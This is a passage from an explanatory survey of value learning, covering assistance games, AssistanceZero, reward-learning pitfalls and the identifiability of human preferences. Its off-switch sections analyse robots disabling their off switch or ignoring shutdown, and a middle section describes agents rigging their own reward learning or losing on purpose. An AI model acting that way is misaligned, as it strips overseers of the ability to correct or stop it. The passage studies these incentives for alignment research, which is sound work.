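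At the start, θ is drawn at random and only the human sees it. Both players then receive the same reward, and an optimal solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. For example, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning brings them coffee instead of wanting coffee itself.

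Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The posterior still summarizes the data, but the human may now also take the robot's beliefs into account when acting.

In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot can make 90 of either, or 50 of each. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, so she makes two of whichever she prefers. If she makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is 0.75 on average and makes 90 more.

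This works badly if θ is 0.52, because the total is then only 92 × 0.52, or 47.8. If she made one of each, and the robot took this to mean that she values them about equally, it would make 50 of each and the total would be 51. She would lose 0.04 on her own items and gain 3.2 on the robot's. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, this raises the total only from 69.0 to 69.3, but it shows that an expert demonstration isn't always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert demonstrations.

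Misreading people can do more damage than this. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) consider a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human wants either a low shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the human wants the tall shape, and assumes that the human acts as if alone.

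Someone who wants the low shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one could start with either block. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the low shape, which raises its probability from 25% to 40%. The robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot rules out the low shape, so she gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help.

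Lazarski and Fisac solve this by changing the robot's model of the human. Their robot assumes that the human chooses each move by considering how a robot would interpret it. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. If the human is fully rational, a single move makes the robot certain of the goal. They prove that this method finds an optimal solution in games where the human can signal each goal with a different move without losing anything.

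Other researchers have questioned such robots because people may not act as teachers. In the block example, suppose the human acts as if alone and starts the tall shape with either block equally often. The new robot then builds the right shape only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the old one. If the human does teach, the new robot is always right and the old one is still right 75% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the new model, accurate or not, gives the human more control over the outcome. This is a good reason to prefer it where people can learn the convention, though a person who doesn't know it may not feel in control.

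People may also still be finding out what they like. In simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a human helped by a robot that ignored the human's learning sometimes did worse than a human acting alone. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that only watches such a person. If the machine can assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for them, but it isn't guaranteed to learn how much they value the others.

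### Helping before the goal is clear

The usual alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward function first and optimise it afterwards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can limit an assistant that helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant can start digging the foundation at once because that requires very little knowledge of the plan, but it should leave decorations, which require specific information, until it has watched the person for longer. It would stand idle while there was useful work to do if it had to learn the whole plan first, and it couldn't use corrections if it stopped learning before it started building. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant once built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

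Laidlaw and colleagues' assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. They first fix a model of the human. Finding the best assistant for that model is then a problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state, as Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

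PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly at helping a person build. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

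AssistanceZero, the paper's own algorithm, extends AlphaZero, which plays games such as chess and Go by searching through sequences of moves. To search this way, an assistant must know the reward for each move and what the human will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the plan, which it represents as probabilities for the block at each location. The same network also suggests actions and estimates future reward. Each output has its own term in the loss. The training houses act as the prior, and the simulator supplies the correct plan for each one.

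| Simulated human | Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | None | 200 | – |
| Imitates people | Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| Imitates people | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | None | 245 | – |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | Network trained to copy an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

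The choice of human model also affected how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Models that maximised reward, including one that approximated the Boltzmann rule, were the worst at predicting what these people did. Models that imitated them predicted best but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes compared with 80% for people. Models that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and generally produced the best assistants.

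Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the network that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a fairly large problem. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full preference training, which they thought would be hard to apply because single actions, such as a step to the left, are difficult to judge. AssistanceZero's training also relied on thousands of simulated games with known right answers, which nobody has for most human values.

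The result also suggests that a joint specification doesn't require a single training signal. The assistant's beliefs and actions depend on each other, so the problem is joint. Yet the algorithm that learned to predict and act from a single signal failed, while AssistanceZero, which used separate losses, succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because AssistanceZero also added search during training.

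*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. It measures success by how far the players fall short of the best pair of policies in hindsight.

### Steering the answer

A machine that both learns a reward function and tries to score well on it may prefer learning some reward functions to others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The reward is 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, because banking is easier to succeed in. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child asks the mother.

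Suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have been better by both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0), so the child has accepted a guaranteed loss on both to choose between them.

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only learning facts about its environment, and those facts determine how probable each reward function is:

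P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

The first factor in the sum is fixed in advance, so the agent cannot alter it. Suppose we tell the child that when parents disagree, each career is equally likely to be right. The child already knows that they disagree, so neither parent's answer would change those odds. The expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, before any deduction for asking, so the child no longer has a reason to give up 1 unit of reward to hear from the mother.

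An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. Its reward function will reward a win for the side it plays, unless it first chooses to swap the two reward functions. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent does swap them, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning. However, they prove that every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments.

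They also simulated the career example on a small grid. When both parents would say doctor, the agent knew this but avoided asking. Until it asked, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely, so it could take the banker's money and count half of its value. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, under which it could have scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by making the reward depend on what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own, but it gains nothing by doing so if the reward is instead what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The drawback is that designers must define a great deal precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning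 process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

Assistance games avoid the problem if the robot interprets people's answers with the same human model that it uses to predict them. Chance fixes θ before the robot acts, so the robot can't change it, and with a shared model the robot's expected posterior equals its prior whatever it does. But if the robot can predict that a leading question will make anyone say "tea", and still treats the answer as volunteered, it can choose what it learns. This is a good argument for designing the human model and the robot's planning model together. Doing so doesn't address a robot that changes what people want, because the game assumes that θ stays the same.

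### The off switch

A person might also want to stop a robot that has learned the wrong thing. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study when a robot would allow this. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know U.

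If the human is perfectly rational, she blocks the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that thought her decision was random would not have this reason to wait.

When people make mistakes, the answer depends on who is more reliable. Suppose the robot thinks that U is 2 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −2 otherwise, and that the human decides correctly with probability r:

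value of acting = 2 × (2p − 1)

value of waiting = 2 × (p + r − 1)

The robot does at least as well by waiting for the human only if r, the probability that the human decides correctly, is at least p, the robot's probability that the action is good. Suppose the action is worth 2 if good and −2 if bad. A human who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 is then right 88% of the time. If p is 80%, waiting is worth 1.36 and acting 1.2, so the robot waits. If p is 90%, waiting is worth 1.56 and acting 1.6, so the robot disables its off switch, despite a 10% chance by its own estimate of doing harm. Disabling the switch is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of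 human error.

However, the robot can make the wrong decision if its model of the human is wrong. If she is actually right 99% of the time, waiting is worth 1.78, and the robot that is 90% sure should wait. It disables the switch instead because it underestimates how often she is right.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the reward function can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot is programmed with this formula and has to learn θ from the human's instructions, but one time in ten a programming mistake turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an instruction to shut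 down. The human then loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. As no outcome is worth more than 2, the human is better off without the robot. Carey says that a wrong prior over θ could easily cause the same problem, but doesn't work through an example.

Another objection, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference, applies even when the model is correct. As the robot learns more, p approaches 0 or 1 and the reason to wait disappears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own results show that this incentive falls to zero along with the uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

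The robot may stop deferring before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. Suppose the robot that was 80% sure could find out U for itself. It could then disable the switch, learn U and act only if the action is good, which would be worth 1.6, compared with 1.36 for waiting. The robot starts out just as uncertain as before, but it no longer needs the human to resolve its uncertainty.

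One reply is that nobody needs to switch off a robot that has correctly learned what people want, because it will do what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this idea and add that the human might still know some fact that the robot doesn't, so her decision about whether to switch it off would remain informative even after the robot had learned her preferences. This gives the robot a reason to defer for longer, but the reason weakens as the robot learns more about the world. The reply also assumes that the robot's final beliefs are true. An off switch is most useful when the robot is confident and wrong, and Carey's faulty robot would be just as confident as a working one.

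Designers could instead keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches that of a correct posterior.

Carey prefers to keep shutdown separate from value learning. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. The game is then worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the state in which the button works will do so. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, the robot will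 avoid the button for any small benefit. Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify on its own, in a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid the module even if the robot's prior or reward function is wrong. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a robot, but doesn't provide a design.

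## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how badly they choose?

Most of the methods so far start with a model of how people choose and infer only what they want. But people make many kinds of mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. A machine cannot work out both what people want and what mistakes they make from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes.

### What a correct human model leaves open

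Some ambiguity remains even if the human model is right. Suppose someone walks to a café and drinks a coffee there. The walk might be worth 0 to them and the coffee 2. Or they might dislike the walk (−3) and love the coffee (5). The trip is worth 2 either way. The two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour if, in the second, every other way into the café is also worth 3 less than in the first, and everything else the person could do there, such as leaving without a drink, is worth 3 more.

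This change is an example of potential shaping. We choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and replace the reward for taking action a in that state with:

new reward(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × average Φ of the next state

Here the discount γ is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with the same reward now. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 3 in the café and 0 elsewhere. The change adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action in state s, so the actions compare as before. Kang gives the proof for the maximum-entropy model, and also a converse that the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar established in 2002. The converse is that if the transition probabilities and the discount are fixed, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping.

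*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for Boltzmann-rational people when rewards can also depend on how an action turns out. A learner then also can't tell how the reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the average is the same. People who always choose perfectly leave a different ambiguity, because their choices show which actions are best but not by how much.

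Better data about whole paths would not remove the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) implies that even someone who knew the exact total reward of every possible path could not rule out potential shaping in which the potential is zero at the start. They would also know nothing about the reward for steps that can't happen in the environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people with a known bias, who may give too much weight to the near future but foresee their own changes of mind. Their behaviour determines their rewards only up to a modified form of potential shaping.

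This ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the same environment as the person, because all the reward functions in the family have the same best policy. It matters when the machine can do something new. Suppose it could bring the coffee to the person's home, which subtracts 1 from the reward. Delivery is worth 2 − 1 = 1 under the first account, and the person would be better off walking, but it is worth 5 − 1 = 4 under the second, and the machine should deliver the coffee.

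Econometricians usually resolve this by assuming they know the reward of one action, called an anchor action, in each state. If the designers knew that leaving the café without a drink was worth 0, they could reject the second account, which makes it worth 3. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to explain the observed behaviour. But if the designers pick the wrong anchor, the machine may make the wrong decision about the delivery.

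Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell a person's actions from a machine's, and is meant to learn how to divide the score between reward and potential. Kang shows that this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action always has the same result in a given state, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

### Planners and rewards

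A more serious ambiguity appears when the human model is unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this model a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

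Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly. It can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

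Suppose someone drinks tea every day except Monday, when they are in a hurry and pick up the coffee jar by mistake. The table lists five pairs, each combining what the person wants with how they choose, that are compatible with this behaviour. Most people would recognise the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate pairs, and the last reverses the first.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising it would pour |
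|---|---|---|
| Tries to get what the person wants, but slips on Mondays | Tea is good | Tea every day |
| Has the whole policy built in and ignores rewards | Everything is worth 0 | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Coffee on Mondays, tea on other days |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Tea on Mondays, coffee on other days |
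| Tries to get what the person wants least, but slips on Mondays | Tea is bad | Coffee every day |

This extends the difficulty with negative β to every pattern of behaviour. Unlike potential shaping, it can reverse what the machine should do even in the environment where the person was acting. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Amin and Singh, who show that watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity. But if the planner is unknown, more environments don't necessarily help, because the policy built into the planner can specify behaviour in those environments too.

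The theorem implies that a machine cannot guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less reward a policy is expected to earn than the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. In a single choice between tea and coffee, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always pours tea could incur a regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin could still incur 1 on average.

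This describes the worst case. To say how badly the machine would probably do, we would need a probability for each planner. Bayesian inference needs these too:

P(policy | R) = sum over planners of P(policy | R, planner) × P(planner)

Without the last factor, the likelihood of a reward function is undefined. So if behaviour is the only evidence, nobody can judge the reward function while the planner is unspecified. This is the strongest support so far for the claim that some parts of a joint specification can't be judged separately.

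### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a machine could choose between planner-reward pairs in the same way. They measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to pairs with shorter programs.

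A short program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the intended pair and its opposite are almost equally complex.

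Two pairs that are almost equally simple can still have very different prior probabilities. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of ten bits means odds of 1,024 to 1, and no observation could change those odds. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers asked for upper limits on the constants in an earlier version, because the number of pairs that counted as simple grew exponentially with them. The revised paper leaves the size of the constant to intuition. This is a gap in the argument, but filling it wouldn't necessarily mean that simplicity would identify the intended pair, since a few bits could just as easily favour its opposite.

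The argument also depends on the description language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. In a language where the intended pair is written as "0", a simplicity prior would rank it first. They exclude such languages by considering only those in which the steps above can be expressed briefly. Someone could design a language to favour the intended pair, but they would first have to know a good deal about that pair, so designing the language would be another way to supply the missing assumption.

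Armstrong and Mindermann make a further claim, that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They put this forward as a conjecture and give three reasons:

- The intended pair has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.
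- Judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational when someone argues with them.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple formula that extracts wants from behaviour.

These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates human behaviour, which is also complex. If brains really do work by planning towards a reward, that program might contain the intended pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. But a brain probably has many parts that affect behaviour, with nothing to mark some as wants and others as sources of error. For example, someone might pay more for wine because it tastes better or, mistakenly, because they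 have just seen a large number, but a policy includes only the payment and not the reason for it.

A similar argument applies to physics, since physicists could explain the universe with a "law" that simply lists everything that happens. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour either theory, but for making predictions it doesn't matter which we use. It does matter with preferences, because two accounts that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results when a machine maximises them. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day, who may want the coffee or may wish they could wake up without it. Similarly, a machine might infer that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because they would want it once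 they had tried it.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem assumes that the learner has only behaviour to learn from, but a complete policy includes what people would say if asked what they want. Trusting those answers requires a mistake model in which people are right about their own wants, and the answers alone can't establish that they are.

Brain data could provide evidence that behaviour doesn't, because the theorem allows a planner to be any function from rewards to policies, regardless of how it works internally. For instance, brain data could count against a planner that looks up every action in a list. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a function that could take a snapshot of the brain and return the person's beliefs, preferences and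 biases. Such a function does seem necessary, because even if brain data rules out some mechanisms, designers still need a rule for deciding which mechanisms count as wanting something.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't provide. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. The assumption could be quite modest, for example that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. That would rule out the last row of the table, though not every degenerate pair.

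People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. *preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. The purpose of what the essay calls the preference stance is to find out what people want so that we can satisfy it.

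This is encouraging for value learning, because designers might be able to give a machine the assumptions that people already share. But people's agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and it is weakest where cultures explain behaviour differently. One of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. That doesn't affect the theorem, but it is a fair criticism of the conjecture about complexity.

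### Learning from tasks with known rewards

One way to supply an assumption is to show the machine tasks in which the designers know what the person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people in small mazes. They were interested in mistakes like that of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that assumes people make only random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late.

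Each maze was a 14 × 14 grid with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. There were twelve kinds of simulated people. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave too much weight to the near future, and some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each kind also had a version with random errors. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. They trained it to predict people's actions from a maze and its rewards, then searched for the rewards that best explained the actions in other mazes.

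They compared two ways around the no-free-lunch theorem, both of which assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first method learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The second had no known rewards. It assumed that people are close to rational, so it first trained the network to copy perfect planners and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a machine would earn by following the inferred rewards, averaged over the twelve kinds of people. The last column shows how well each method predicted a perfect planner's actions after the walls moved.

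| Method | Share of best possible reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start near rational, then learn both together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the theorem well. Of the five methods, the one with no assumption about rationality predicted actions best but was the worst at recovering the reward, recovering almost none of it. Its score was 2.6% for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with the person.

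Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. With people who planned perfectly, an exact model recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. But this comparison covers only people for whom the exact model is correct. Averaged over all twelve kinds of people, that model recovered only 71.9%.

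In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks in which they have examples of both. They prove that, under certain technical conditions and with unlimited training data, the network's output approaches the average reward function under the correct posterior. A machine that acts on this output then does as well on average as the behaviour allows. The theorem places no limit on how irrational the behaviour can be, but it requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

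On Shah and colleagues' mazes, this method recovered nearly all the reward for all twelve kinds of people. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it does better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. They also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and move an object. The demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

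The method can cope even with an arm that reliably reaches in the wrong direction, because the network can learn to undo a consistent error. Random errors do more damage because they destroy information. The method also needs plenty of data for hard tasks. In a version of the pick-and-place task where the arm circled a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states for each. When the labels didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, it sometimes found places where the inferred reward was high but the true reward wasn't.

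The known rewards take the place of a normative assumption. If someone reversed the sign of every label, the network would learn the reversed rewards equally well. In a simulator the labels are correct because the experimenters wrote the rewards, but for most human values nobody has such labels. Designers might take labels from simple tasks where the goal is obvious and hope that people make the same mistakes in more important tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

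### Learning from someone who is still learning

Another option is to assume something about how a person's mistakes change over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who are still finding out what they like. Their weaker assumption was that average losses from poor choices shrink towards zero. We can infer little about preferences from this assumption. For example, someone who drinks tea every day may like tea far more than coffee, or may like both equally. Their behaviour is the same in either case, and they have lost nothing.

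Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming more. In their model, the person always follows the Boltzmann rule, using current estimates of how good each option is, and these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The machine is given β. It counts how often the person has chosen each option and calculates which rewards would produce those frequencies. The machine can start estimating rewards once the person has tried every option, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on its total error. If the person learns fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero.

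For example, suppose β is 1 and someone picks tea 60% of the time in their first 100 choices and 80% of the time after that. The true gap is 1.39. After 1,000 choices the overall frequency is 78%, so the machine estimates a gap of 1.27. After 10,000 choices the early ones matter less, so the frequency is 79.8% and the estimate is 1.37.

The guarantee depends on the person still making mistakes. Someone who settled on tea for good would stop providing evidence about coffee, whereas a Boltzmann chooser keeps picking coffee at a rate that shows how much they like it. The result therefore replaces one difficult assumption about how people choose with another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the Boltzmann rule isn't a good model of limited thinking, because following it perfectly would require a person to know all the rewards exactly. Their results are theoretical, so they don't show how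 well the method would work with real people.

### Estimating how far ahead people look

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people consider everything that could follow from an action. Kim and colleagues instead assume that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation.

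Their method has several planners that optimise the same reward function but look different distances ahead, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the crossing task. A separate network estimates how much weight each planner has in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes the methods hadn't seen.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
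|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several distances, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several distances, weights change with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves predictions of people's actions. In the crossing task, most of the improvement comes from limiting foresight at all, while in the overtaking task about half comes from letting the limit change with the situation. However, plain imitation predicts even better, and Shah and colleagues' results show that good predictions aren't evidence of a correct reward function.

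Kim and colleagues compare their reward function with the one that the standard method infers, but they don't test whether theirs matches what the participants wanted. The correlation between the two is about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Two runs of the same method agree about as closely, so changing the planner improved the predictions without changing the inferred reward much. In the crossing task, both reward functions assign a higher value to walking forward than to standing still in all ten types of situation, although the participants more often stood still in six of them. The method attributes this difference to planning, but a different division between planner and reward could have led to the conclusion that people like waiting.

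This division is possible because Kim and colleagues assume that the same reward applies at every distance and that the planners have a particular form. They also set the potential to zero, which selects one reward function from the family that potential shaping would otherwise allow. The estimated foresight may still be informative about people. On the highway, participants with higher scores for impulsive action changed their foresight more when a car was close ahead. But the measure of this change was only weakly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model.

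They fitted the weights for the different distances only after learning the reward function, because this gave better predictions than learning both at once. But in Shah and colleagues' mazes, learning the planner and the rewards together achieved 86.4% of the best possible reward, slightly more than the 85.0% from alternating between them. So it isn't clear that a machine should learn the reward function and the planner in a single step, even where each can only be interpreted in light of the other.

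## Can behaviour separate what people want from what they believe?

Even when someone never makes a mistake in choosing, a machine may not be able to infer what they want from their choices, because every choice depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Taking a can of anchovies shows a liking for anchovies only if the shopper knew what was in the can. Decision theorists worked on this problem decades before anyone tried to build a value learner.

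### Trading probability for utility

Suppose a woman is packing for a weekend away and has room for one pair of shoes. Sandals are useful only if it is sunny and boots only if it rains, and the wrong shoes are worth 0 to her. According to expected utility theory, she packs whatever scores highest on:

value of an act = sum over states of P(state) × utility of what the act brings in that state

She packs the sandals. The table gives two possible explanations.

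| Explanation | Chance of sun | Utility of sandals in sun | Utility of boots in rain | Value of packing sandals | Value of packing boots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks sun and rain are equally likely | 50% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| She expects rain but cares more about sunny days | 25% | 20 | 1.33 | 5 | 1 |

The formula depends only on probability times utility. If we halve the probability of sun and double the utility of everything that could happen in the sun, her choices stay the same, provided we also lower the utilities in rain to offset its higher probability. For example, trainers might be worth 4 in sun and 1 in rain to a woman who thinks the two equally likely. If she thinks the chance of sun is only one in four, they could instead be worth 8 and 0.67. Packing them is worth 2.5 either way. The same adjustment works for any other shoes, so we couldn't work out which probability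 she believes by watching her choose between more kinds.

Both explanations predict her packing equally well. But suppose a machine packs for her, using a reliable forecast that gives a 10% chance of sun. If her utilities are 10 and 2, the boots are worth 1.8 and the sandals 1, so it should pack the boots. If they are 20 and 1.33, the sandals are worth 2 and the boots 1.2, so it should pack the sandals. The ambiguity matters here because the machine has better information than she does, which is a common reason for wanting a machine's help.

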